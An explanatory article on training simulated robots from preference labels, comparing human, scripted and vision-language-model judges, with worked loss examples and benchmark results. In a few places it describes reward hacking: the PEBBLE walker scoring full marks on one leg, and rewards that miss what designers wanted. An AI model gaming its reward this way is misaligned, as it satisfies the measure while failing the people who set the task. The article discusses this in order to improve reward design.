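# Preference labels from vision-language models and from people in the training of agents

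## How do agents learn from comparisons, and what would a VLM judge replace?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, from comparisons of its own behaviour. A labeller looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from many such choices to score behaviour, and the agent learns to earn high scores. For years the labeller was either a person or a program standing in for a person. Since 2024 researchers have also used vision-language models (VLMs) as labellers, such as Gemini or GPT-4o, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A VLM judge is a VLM that compares or rates an agent's behaviour against a stated task.

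In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings at each time step and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward. Someone must write the reward in advance, which is the laborious part. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, note that engineers have installed accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to detect pouring, just to measure success. A written reward can also have flaws that show only after training. On a standard simulation benchmark, the two-legged walker in *PEBBLE* reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Scoring well without doing what the designers wanted is called reward hacking.

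Comparisons let people train an agent without writing a reward function. Most people would struggle to score a robot's half-successful attempt to open a drawer consistently, but they can usually tell which of two attempts went better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the idea work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Much of the VLM work builds on a later version, PEBBLE.

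### Once round the loop

PEBBLE begins before anyone gives a label. An untrained policy moves at random, and two clips of random twitching leave a labeller nothing to choose between. So the agent first explores without a task, on an artificial reward that grows with the distance between its current state and the states it has already visited. In the PEBBLE experiments this phase took 10,000 time steps. Then the loop starts:

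1. The agent acts. The algorithm stores every step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience, together with the reward that the current reward model assigns to it.
2. At fixed intervals the algorithm draws pairs of segments from the buffer. A segment is the piece of behaviour under comparison, anything from a single image to a whole trajectory. The algorithm can draw pairs at random, or favour those on which the reward model is close to undecided or on which several reward models disagree.
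3. The labeller marks one segment as better, or marks the two as equal. Many implementations also allow an abstention, "cannot tell", and discard that pair.
4. The algorithm fits the reward model to the labels collected so far.
5. It goes back through the replay buffer and overwrites every stored reward with the new model's value.
6. It updates the policy on this relabelled experience, and the agent acts again.

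Step 5, relabelling, matters a good deal. PEBBLE updates its policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that saves effort by reusing old experience. Without relabelling, that experience would carry rewards from outdated reward models, and the policy would train on contradictory rewards. When Lee, Smith and Abbeel switched the components on one at a time for a four-legged walking task, relabelling brought a large gain and the initial exploration added more. Relabelling also means that a label given late in training changes the rewards for all of the agent's past experience, so a labeller's habits affect more than the clips that the labeller saw.

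### From a choice to a number

The reward model has to output a reward for every step, while the labels only say that one segment beat another. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It turns the difference between two segments' total rewards into a probability that the labeller prefers the first. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model, $s$ and $a$ for states and actions, and $A$ and $B$ for the two segments:

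$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)}$$

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gave high probability to the choice that the labeller actually made:

$$L = -\big[\,y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

Here $(y_A, y_B)$ is $(1,0)$ if the labeller chose $A$, $(0,1)$ if the labeller chose $B$, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie.

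Suppose the reward model's totals for a pair are 2.0 for $A$ and 1.2 for $B$. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 3.32, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers $A$ is 7.39 / 10.71, or about 0.69. If the labeller chooses $A$, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, and training widens the gap between the totals a little. If the labeller chooses $B$, the loss is about 1.17 and training narrows the gap. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the label that contradicts the model's prediction produces a correction more than twice as strong as the one that agrees with it. The stronger correction helps when the model is wrong and the labeller is right, but it harms the agent's training when the label is wrong.

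The formula also assumes that labellers almost never choose wrongly when the gap between two segments is large. The predicted chance of a "wrong" choice is below 1% at a gap of 5 and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. But people make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and his co-authors built in a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random.

Another difficulty is that the loss contains only sums over whole segments. A total of 2.0 might come from one decisive step or from a hundred unremarkable ones, and the same label fits both cases. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, a method that merges the preferences of a VLM and a text-only language model, treat this as a problem that would remain even if every label were of expert quality. Each comparison carries very little information, so the reward model needs many overlapping comparisons, and therefore many labels, to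 learn which steps matter.

### People, scripted teachers and VLM judges

The loss does not depend on who supplied $y$. In practice, the label comes from a person (a human label), a VLM judge (a VLM label, or synthetic preference) or a scripted teacher. Most labels in the robotics literature come from scripted teachers, which are programs that use the benchmark's own reward function to add up the reward in each segment and pick the one with the larger total.

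Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) write in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, that researchers use scripted teachers because testing an algorithm with real people is too slow and because a known reward lets them measure exactly how well the agent did. They also call perfect scripted answers unrealistic, and their benchmark includes teachers with deliberate flaws. One errs 10% of the time, another gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its start, and a third skips pairs in which neither clip shows anything useful.

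The scripted teacher is a convenience, and papers often obscure what it is by calling it "oracle", "ground truth", "simulated human" or occasionally just "human". In the PRIMT paper's cost comparison, the row for human feedback combines the performance of a scripted teacher with an estimate of what people would charge. The claim that PRIMT nearly matches the performance of human feedback for over 92% less money is therefore not based on a comparison with real human labellers.

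A scripted teacher is a poor substitute for a person for at least two reasons. It distinguishes segments whose rewards differ only in the third decimal place, which no one watching a video could do. It also inherits every mistake in the reward it uses. The benchmark's reward allowed the walker to use only one leg, so a scripted teacher would have accepted that too. With 200 answers from human labellers (the authors themselves), the PEBBLE walker learned to use both legs.

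Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) measured how far human and scripted labels diverge in practice in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* "Synthetic" here means scripted; the study used no VLM. They had 50 people label each pair of clips on three tasks for a simulated walker and took the majority answer. They then trained one set of agents on those labels and another on a scripted teacher's. The scores below are fractions of what an agent achieves when trained directly on the benchmark reward.

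| Task | After first round of labels: human | After first round: scripted | After last round: human | After last round: scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

People taught the walker better than the scripted teacher did while it was flailing, but worse once it came close to the target and the differences between clips became small. Some of the late gap may be an artefact, because performance was measured with the same function that the scripted teacher uses to label clips. But that doesn't explain all of it, since the "walk" learned from human labels had both feet off the ground at once, which makes it a run. Metcalf and her co-authors still conclude that scripted labels are good enough for developing and debugging algorithms. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than saying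 that results obtained with a scripted teacher also hold for people.

### What human labels cost

The argument for replacing people is mostly that it would save time and money. In their slides presenting PRIMT, Wang and colleagues give the need as about 10,000 human comparisons and about 84 hours, or some 30 seconds per comparison. That figure is rough, and contractors in the 2017 experiments needed only 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips of one or two seconds each. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. Longer clips of more intricate tasks presumably explain part of the difference.

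Wang and colleagues estimate that 20,000 labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000 on crowdsourcing platforms, at 5 to 10 cents each. At 30 seconds a label, that comes to $6 to $12 an hour, so the estimate assumes modest pay. They compare this with average GPT-4o fees, at the prices of the time, of about $57 to $84 per task for a judge that sees only images and $80 to $124 for PRIMT, which makes more calls.

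Training an agent from human labels can take little human time. PEBBLE taught a simulated hopper to do a backflip with 50 human answers and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and no behaviour took more than an hour of human time. More tasks require more labels, since each task needs its own reward model. The number grows faster still when one person's opinion is not reliable enough and several people must judge each pair. Metcalf and her colleagues collected 200 pairs in each of ten rounds, with 50 people judging every pair, for a total of 100,000 answers per task. Labels are also needed during training, on behaviour the agent has only just produced, so a person has to be available whenever a new batch arrives, whereas a VLM can answer at any hour.

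### Where AI labels came from

The idea of using a model to give the preferences comes from work on chatbots. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model compare pairs of responses against short written principles, then trained a preference model on its answers. They used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI labels with human labels and estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. Human evaluators preferred the AI-labelled system's summaries to those of a baseline trained with neither kind of label 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-labelled system, a difference that was not statistically significant.

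Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, applied the method to an agent that plays NetHack, a dungeon game that displays a line of text on 10% to 20% of its screens. They showed pairs of these messages to the language model Llama 2, let it choose one or abstain, and fitted a reward model with essentially the loss given above. An agent trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Motif relies on the text that the game supplies. VLMs extend the method to settings without such text, such as images from a robot's camera. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, replaced the human labeller in PEBBLE with a VLM that compares the images directly.

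### What stays with people

Statistically, replacing the human judge with a VLM is a small change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, describes it as replacing the probability that a human prefers one output with the probability that an AI does. The review then raises the questions of how closely the AI's probability matches the human's and how its bias affects subsequent learning. Only step 3 of the loop above changes, and the sampling, loss, relabelling and policy update can stay the same.

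A VLM judge with a written task description does the same job as people who apply someone else's idea of the task. The 2017 contractors worked from a description of one or two sentences, and Metcalf's participants were also told what success looked like. In PEBBLE, the researchers who taught the robot to wave its leg had made up the behaviour themselves, and could recognise it in a clip without ever having written it down. A VLM can't take over that role, because someone still has to put the goal into words and decide what counts as success. Even in Constitutional AI, where the model made all the harmlessness comparisons, people wrote the ten or so principles and, by their own account, chose them in a fairly ad hoc way.

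The one-legged walker shows how much the wording of a task description can matter. If the description requires only that the robot walk forward without falling, a one-legged gait satisfies it. A person watching the clip would object at once. A VLM might also mark the clip down based on its general knowledge of walking, but that standard would come from its training data rather than from anyone who set the task.

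## How does a VLM's answer become a reward?

RL-VLM-F (2024) replaces the labeller in PEBBLE with a VLM. The user writes one sentence describing the goal, such as "to open the drawer", and the algorithm produces the labels, the reward model and the policy without further human input. Later methods commonly extend RL-VLM-F or use it as a baseline.

### From two images to a label

As the agent practises, the algorithm saves a camera image of every step. At intervals it sends randomly chosen pairs of these images to the VLM. In the robot-arm tasks of RL-VLM-F, Wang and colleagues sent 40 pairs after every 4,000 steps. The two images can come from different attempts and different moments in them, so one may show a half-open drawer and the other a drawer that the gripper has not yet touched.

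The VLM labels each pair of images using two prompts. In response to the first, it describes in free text what each image shows and whether the two differ in terms of achieving the goal. The second prompt repeats the questions, includes that answer and requests a single number: 0 if the first image achieves the goal better, 1 if the second does, and −1 if the answer expresses uncertainty or reports no difference. The second prompt contains no images, so a text-only language model could handle it, but Wang and colleagues used the same VLM for simplicity. They changed only the goal sentence between tasks.

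The algorithm discards every pair labelled −1. This wastes two VLM calls per pair, but early in training many pairs show two nearly identical failures, and a forced choice between them would be little better than random.

### From labels to a reward

The reward model learns from the remaining labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, in a simpler form than before, because a segment here is a single image. Each sum over time steps has only one term, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers image $A$ to image $B$ becomes

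$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B))}}$$

With one image per segment, there is no doubt about which step earned the label. The price is that the judge sees no motion.

As in PEBBLE, the network also limits its output to between −1 and 1. The rewards of two images can therefore differ by at most 2, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers one of them can never exceed about 0.88. However many labels agree, the model leaves at least a 12% chance that the judge would choose the other image. This minimum is a side effect of RL-VLM-F's design, whereas Christiano and his co-authors built in a smaller one on purpose. They assume that 10% of answers are random, which gives a 5% chance of a wrong choice because half of the random answers are right by luck.

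After each round of labels, the algorithm rescores the whole replay buffer, as in PEBBLE. The agent then receives the current image's score at every step. If it has the drawer open by step 100 of a 500-step episode, it receives a high score for the other 400 steps. Opening the drawer sooner therefore gives a higher total reward, even though the goal sentence doesn't mention speed.

The policy works from the state, a short list of numbers that the simulator supplies. In the robot-arm tasks, the state has 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal. Only the VLM and the reward model receive images. RL-VLM-F therefore needs only images and a sentence to produce a reward, but the agent in these experiments had precise information that a robot with only a camera would lack.

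A VLM can provide the reward directly, by judging at every step whether things are improving, or its labels can be used to train a network to make that judgment. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a successor to RL-VLM-F, compared the two methods. The trained network gave better results and needed about one-twentieth as many VLM queries. Its results were probably better because a network fitted to thousands of labels smooths over individual mistakes, while direct queries pass each mistake to the agent. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) explores a third option, training the policy directly on the VLM's preferences.

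### The 2024 experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks. The drawer, soccer and sweeping tasks come from Meta-World, a benchmark built around a simulated robot arm. The cloth, rope and water tasks come from SoftGym, which simulates materials that bend or flow.

| Task | Goal | What the policy sees | Most pairs the VLM could label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 4 numbers | 10,000 |
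| Open Drawer | Pull a drawer open | 39 numbers | 20,000 |
| Soccer | Push a ball into a goal | 39 numbers | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | Sweep a cube into a hole | 39 numbers | 20,000 |
| Fold Cloth | Fold a cloth along its diagonal | Positions of the gripper and 64 points on the cloth | 500 |
| Straighten Rope | Pull a tangled rope straight | 36 numbers | 12,000 |
| Pass Water | Move a glass to a target without spilling | 7 numbers | 12,000 |

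They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They used Gemini-Pro as the judge in every task except Fold Cloth, where it did poorly and they switched to GPT-4V. That task had so few labels because of OpenAI's usage quota for GPT-4V.

The researchers made the VLM's task easier in several ways. They made the robot arm transparent in the Meta-World images so that the VLM would focus on the object, adjusted the camera to put the object near the centre, and started the gripper close to it. Hiding the arm is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot, they note, someone would have to erase it from the images with inpainting software.

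In the same training setup, VLM labels matched or beat labels from a scripted teacher on six of the seven tasks, all but Fold Cloth. This comparison doesn't show whether VLM labels match human ones. It takes more noisy labels than perfect ones to train an equally good reward model, so the limit on the number of labels may have hurt performance on Fold Cloth as much as the VLM's errors in judging images did.

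On Sweep Into, the VLM-labelled agents did better than the script-labelled ones. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the benchmark's reward, which includes a bonus for grasping the cube. An agent can push the cube into the hole without grasping it, and the goal sentence was only about the distance between the cube and the hole.

When the researchers plotted the learned rewards along an expert's successful run, the curves were noisy and dipped many times while the task was progressing. The reward still peaked where progress was greatest in Open Drawer and Soccer, but not in Sweep Into, even though that was the task on which VLM labels had beaten the scripted ones. A reward evidently does not have to track progress closely to train a good policy, at least on tasks this simple.

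The researchers also tried merging the two prompts into one. The two-stage version did better on three of the four tasks they tested.

### Reruns with newer judges

Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V are long out of date, so the 2024 scores are mainly of historical interest. Several groups have since rerun RL-VLM-F as a baseline with newer models.

Chen and colleagues used Gemini-2.0-Flash on six of the original tasks, leaving out Fold Cloth, and RL-VLM-F succeeded 100% of the time on all six. They tested the best checkpoint from each run on five episodes, which inflates every method's results, but these tasks are no longer hard enough to separate good methods from mediocre ones. They also found that a single short prompt was enough for Gemini 2.0, so using two stages may have helped only weaker models. In four Minecraft tasks, such as milking a cow or fighting a spider, RL-VLM-F succeeded only 29% to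 53% of the time.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, reran the method with Gemini-1.5-Pro. It still did well on Open Drawer but almost failed in ALFRED, a simulated household where one policy has to learn many tasks at once. They attribute the poor result to having too few labels, about 75 comparisons per task, compared with thousands in Meta-World.

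In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images in one query. They fitted the reward model with the Plackett-Luce formula, which treats a ranking as repeatedly choosing the best remaining image. In each of three Meta-World tasks, at least one ranking size did about as well as RL-VLM-F or better. Choosing the best of three sizes after seeing the results favours the new method, so it is fairer to conclude that rankings work about as well as pairs. Rankings need fewer VLM calls, since RL-VLM-F makes two for every pair.

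If the VLM judges pairs poorly, its labels can harm training. The small VLMs in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) rarely answered −1, so the filter for unclear pairs removed few of them. On tasks where the labels were bad, agents trained with RL-VLM-F did worse than agents that received a reward only on success and no VLM labels.

### Why not ask for a score?

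A VLM can also score a single image. Wang and colleagues included this as a baseline called VLM Score. They asked the same models for a number between 0 and 1, where 1 meant the goal was achieved, and trained a reward model to predict that number. VLM Score did worse than RL-VLM-F on all seven tasks with the same number of queries.

The failure is clearest in Open Drawer, where the reward that VLM Score learned stayed at 0 throughout an expert's run, even as the drawer opened. Wang and colleagues think an untrained agent opens the drawer so rarely that most of the VLM's scores during training were 0, and the network learned to predict 0 everywhere.

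The arithmetic of the two losses explains why. Suppose 95 of every 100 images score 0 and the other five score 0.2. A network that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.002, so learning to distinguish the images would barely reduce the loss. But a network that gives every state the same reward gives the agent no direction. With comparisons, a reward model that scores all images equally predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair and has a loss of 0.69 on each label. As long as the labels contain any pattern, training pushes the model to give images different rewards. Comparisons can also rank two failures. A drawer open by one centimetre and a drawer open by two might both score 0, yet a judge that can see the difference will prefer the second.

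The VLM's scores also have to be consistent. If it gives an image 0.3 on one occasion and 0.5 on another, the reward model is trained on contradictory targets. Comparisons don't require the VLM to keep a consistent scale, because the reward model learns one from many overlapping choices.

Still, VLM Score failed partly because of how the network learned from the scores. Luu and colleagues asked for coarse ratings, such as bad, average or good, and had the same problem. Early in training, nearly everything was rated "bad", and the reward model collapsed towards always predicting that rating. They fixed this by including examples of every rating in each training batch and giving rare ratings more weight. They also switched to a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels, which helped most. With those changes, ratings beat RL-VLM-F and the other baselines on six of seven tasks or groups of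 tasks. Moving to a finer scale with four levels made results worse on both tasks where they tried it, probably because the VLM applied the levels inconsistently.

So comparisons have an advantage over naively fitted scores, especially when the agent fails most of the time. But the 2024 result doesn't show that a VLM's absolute judgements are useless.

### Why not measure similarity?

The older alternative uses no written answers at all. A vision-language embedding model such as CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training places images close to their own captions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used that closeness directly as a reward, a method they call VLM-RM. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the vector for the current image and $\mathbf{g}$ the vector for the goal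 sentence, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R = \frac{\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{s}\|\,\|\mathbf{g}\|}$$

With CLIP, there are no labels to collect and no reward model to fit. CLIP is also fast. Chen and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds per query for CLIP and 0.38 seconds for Phi-3.5-Vision, a small VLM, on the same graphics card.

Much of what an image vector encodes has nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added an optional second sentence describing the scene in a neutral state, for instance "a humanoid robot" beside the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". With $\mathbf{b}$ for the neutral sentence, $L$ for the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and all vectors scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

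$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\,\big\|^2$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this expands to $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 2\,\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$, which is the plain cosine again. At $\alpha = 1$ it keeps only the part of the image vector along the line from neutral to goal. Most values of $\alpha$ in between worked better than either extreme.

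Given one sentence per task, the method trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits, sit in the lotus position, stand up and raise its arms, with a 100% success rate on each. "Hands on hips" reached 64%, and "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" both scored 0%. One author judged success by watching 100 runs per task and counting those in which the humanoid held the pose at least half the time. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the kneeling agent succeeded 36% of the time, and more realistic textures alone raised that to 91%.

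In the RL-VLM-F experiment, similarity rewards from CLIP and from BLIP-2, a related model, solved only CartPole. Rocamonde and colleagues had already suggested that their own failures may have occurred because CLIP does not register small visual differences, such as that between a humanoid with crossed arms and one that is simply standing. Manipulation tasks depend largely on such differences. CLIP learned from captions, and two photographs of a drawer, one open by five centimetres and the other by ten, could have the same caption. A VLM judge is shown both images and asked how they differ.

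Chen and colleagues got better results from CLIP than the 2024 experiment did, with scores of 100% on CartPole, Straighten Rope and Soccer at the best checkpoint, but only 33% on Open Drawer and 0% on Pass Water. They also used CLIP's score to choose between the images in 100 drawer pairs, and its accuracy was 7%. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so CLIP was almost always ranking the drawers backwards, a systematic error that more data would not average out.

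These comparisons may be a little unfair to VLM-RM, because its results depend heavily on the size of the model. Of the four CLIP models that Rocamonde and colleagues tried on kneeling, only the largest had any success, and the others scored 0%. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, likewise found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents. Yet Chen and colleagues ran their baseline with a CLIP model about the size of one that had failed at kneeling, and *MVR* (2026) used another of the three that had failed. Size is unlikely to explain every failure, though, since even the largest CLIP model could not teach the humanoid to cross its arms. Differences in data and architecture can also be mistaken for differences in method. When Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language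 Reward Models*, gave several fine-tuned embedding models the same architecture and data, a simple older training objective beat the newer ones.

### What has to be visible, and what has to be said

RL-VLM-F assumes that the judge can see how good a state is, and in these experiments the judge saw one still image of it. This works for drawers and ropes, but it would not have identified the one-legged walker, since an image of a normal stride may also show one foot in the air. Force, speed and the order of events are just as hard to judge from a single image.

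A reward model that scores single images can't represent some tasks, even when the judge makes no mistakes. Chen and colleagues built a small example in which the agent has to keep moving clockwise round a closed loop. Each position should score higher than the one before it, but after a full lap the starting point would have to score higher than itself. Their agent failed to learn the task with this kind of reward. It succeeded when the reward depended on whether the current image showed progress over an earlier one. VLM-AR3L combines both kinds of reward, and in the four Minecraft tasks it raised success rates to between 52% and 95%.

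The method also needs a goal that can be stated in a sentence. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the reward will be wrong whenever the text leaves out something the person wanted, and that this is more likely in more complex tasks. They recommend independent monitoring of agents trained this way.

Even simple goals need careful wording. Wang and colleagues described the soccer task as moving the ball into the goal and the drawer task as opening the drawer. When Chen and colleagues reran these tasks, they asked instead for the smallest distance between ball and goal and for the widest drawer opening. Unlike the original wording, which describes only success, the revised wording also specifies how to rank two failures. This matters early in training, when the agent almost never succeeds and most of the images the VLM compares show failures.

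## What should the VLM be shown, and what should it be asked?

RL-VLM-F shows its judge one still image per segment and asks which of two images is better. Later methods change what the judge is shown, the question, or how the answer is used. The experiments below used GPT-4o and Gemini models of the same generation, so some of the gains may shrink with newer judges.

### Drawing the path

Suppose a robot arm opens a drawer twice, going straight to the handle the first time and wandering over the table before finding it the second time. The last images of the two attempts may be almost identical, so a judge that sees only those images has no basis for preferring either attempt. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the gripper's route onto the last image. The program projects the gripper's recorded positions onto the image using the camera's known position, orientation and focal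 length, then joins them with a line that starts bright yellow and darkens towards the end. GPT-4o then compares two of these annotated images using the same two-stage prompting as RL-VLM-F.

On pairs with nearly identical end states, the sketches raised label accuracy from 68% to 84%, excluding abstentions. The reference labels came from a scripted teacher that compared the rewards of whole trajectories, so they depended partly on what happened before the last frame, which the judge was not shown without the sketches. The sketches also reduced errors on pairs that differed more, but by a smaller amount.

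A sketch shows where the gripper went and in what order. It doesn't show force or how the object moved, and a long pause appears at most as a jump in colour. Movement towards or away from the camera looks shorter than it was. Singh and her co-authors add that occlusions and unusual viewpoints make sketches harder to produce.

VARP also changes how the reward model learns. To the usual loss on the VLM's labels, it adds a term that depends on the agent's current policy $\pi$:

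$$L = L_{\text{VLM}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[-\sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory that the current policy produces, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. Minimising this term raises the learned reward for whatever the agent is currently doing, whether or not it succeeds, although Singh and colleagues describe the term as a guard against giving large rewards to unsuccessful behaviour. This can help when a run is going well, because the newest behaviour is usually the best so far, but it would also reward a bad habit that the agent had settled into.

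They tested this term on its own with a scripted teacher, and it raised returns on simulated locomotion tasks by 20% to 30%. That experiment can't show whether the term compensates for a VLM's mistakes, since it included no such mistakes. With both the sketches and the term, VARP succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time on the drawer, soccer and sweeping tasks, compared with under 50% for standard VLM methods. The arm started in random positions, sometimes out of view, whereas in the 2024 experiment it had started near the object. Because VARP introduced the sketches and the term together, we can't tell from this result how much the better labels contributed.

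### Choosing frames

The other way to show movement is to send several images. PLARE, the method in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*, sends the first, middle and last frame of each segment. In preliminary experiments, three frames showed the VLM enough of the movement, and sending many more, such as 30, made queries much slower.

PRIMT selects frames by looking for moments when something changes. Wang and colleagues combine three sets of frames:

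- moments when the robot barely moves, which often mark the end of a step such as a grasp;
- moments when the path differs most from a smoothed copy of itself, which mark sharp turns and sudden stops;
- boundaries between phases of movement, which a standard change-point algorithm finds.

PRIMT adds the first and last frames to those it selects, giving about 10 to 20 frames per trajectory on Meta-World. It selects frames using the robot's state and action data rather than the images, with thresholds that need setting for each benchmark. The speed below which a robot counts as "barely moving" is 13 times higher for the walking robots than for the Meta-World arm. None of PRIMT's ablations replaces the chosen frames with evenly spaced ones, so it's unclear whether the selection is worth the extra work.

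### Adding a judge that reads coordinates

Even a good set of frames leaves out some of what happened. In one Door Open example from the PRIMT paper, two attempts fail and look alike, and GPT-4o can't choose between them from the frames. Given the robot's coordinates as text instead, it prefers the attempt in which the gripper moved steadily towards the handle. In another pair, both attempts succeed, and only the coordinates show that one arm hesitated and drifted backwards.

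The text-only judge makes mistakes of its own. It rated two attempts as equal even though one gripper had touched the hinge side of the door instead of the handle. In another case, its output stated that both attempts had opened the door, although the images clearly showed that only one had.

PRIMT therefore queries a language model and a VLM separately. The language model receives the states and actions as lists of numbers, and the VLM receives the keyframes. Each model analyses the two trajectories, picks one or abstains, then checks its decision and gives a confidence from 0 to 1. PRIMT repeats every query several times, shuffling the order of the trajectories, and takes the majority answer. If a VLM favours whichever trajectory comes first, shuffling makes its votes disagree.

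The confidence in the majority answer combines two quantities:

$$C = \alpha\,\bar C + (1-\alpha)\,\dot C$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average confidence the judge stated in the votes for the winning answer, $\dot C$ is the share of all votes that went to that answer, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. Suppose four of five votes favour trajectory A, with an average stated confidence of 0.8. Then $C$ = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.80. If only three of five votes agree but their average stated confidence is 0.95, $C$ is 0.775, so the second answer ranks below the first, although it would rank higher on stated confidence alone.

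$C$ can still be too high when the VLM is a bad judge. A VLM that always picks the first trajectory, whatever it contains, might give three of its five votes to one answer. If it states a confidence of 0.9 each time, $C$ is 0.75. PRIMT shuffles the order at random, so there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five queries use the same order, which would make this VLM's vote unanimous. Showing each order equally often would prevent that.

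When the two judges disagree, PRIMT resolves the conflict with weighted if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true, a technique called probabilistic soft logic:

- If the judges agree and at least one is confident, their answer stands.
- If they disagree, the VLM's answer gains support when the VLM is confident and the two sets of keyframes look different, as measured by CLIP.
- The language model's answer gains support when that model is confident and one trajectory is jerkier than the other.
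- If neither judge is confident, PRIMT abstains.

Each condition has a truth value between 0 and 1, and the value of "P and Q" is max(0, P + Q − 1). Suppose the VLM and the language model disagree, each with a confidence of 0.8, and the visual difference scores 0.9 while the difference in jerkiness scores 0.6. The VLM's answer gets support of 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, and the language model's gets 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. If the rules have equal weights, PRIMT chooses the VLM's answer. It finds the final answer by minimising the total weighted violation of all the rules.

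To check the reasoning behind the rules, Wang and his co-authors had human experts label 200 pairs of button-pressing trajectories. The VLM agreed with the experts more often when the two trajectories looked more different, and the language model agreed more often when the two differed more in jerkiness. These trends are rough because the researchers split the pairs into 20 groups of about ten. Still, the rules seem to matter, since replacing them with "trust the more confident judge" severely hurt the trained agent's performance on the two tasks used for ablations, more than removing the repeated votes did.

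GPT-4o can take both text and images in a single query. Wang and colleagues tried giving it everything at once in a baseline called PrefMul, with the same inputs and prompt, and the resulting agents performed poorly. They think so much unmerged input overwhelmed the model, which is plausible given 10 to 20 images per trajectory and long columns of numbers, but they didn't test this directly. A single query also produces only one answer, so there is no second answer to compare it with and expose a mistake. PrefMul differs from PRIMT in other ways too, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of separate judges alone. A newer model might handle the combined input better.

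### Giving the judge something to compare

PRIMT adds 200 trajectories to the agent's memory before training begins, to avoid early pairs in which both trajectories are aimless. A language model generates them by planning the task in steps, writing Python code for each step, and running the code with different starting positions and settings. Some of these trajectories fail, but even a failed attempt to press a button is clearly better than random movement, so the judge can choose between them. Without these trajectories, PRIMT abstained more often and learned more slowly at first, but reached similar performance in the end.

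The second addition concerns which steps deserve the credit. After a clear preference, a language model edits the better trajectory at one important moment, for example by inserting a hesitation before the gripper closes. If the language model then judges the edited version to be worse, PRIMT trains the reward model on the pair with an extra loss. At the edited steps, the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\hat r(\text{edited}) - \hat r(\text{original})}\big)$$

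which is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to a single step. At all other steps, the loss penalises any difference in reward between the two versions. Unlike an ordinary comparison, this loss specifies where the difference in reward should lie.

Removing the edited trajectories, or just the extra loss, clearly lowered final performance and made the learned reward follow the benchmark's reward less closely. Wang and colleagues measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and negative when the learned reward does worse than a constant equal to the average. On a cube-stacking task, PRIMT scored 0.78 with the edited trajectories and −2.28 without them, while RL-VLM-F scored −1.50.

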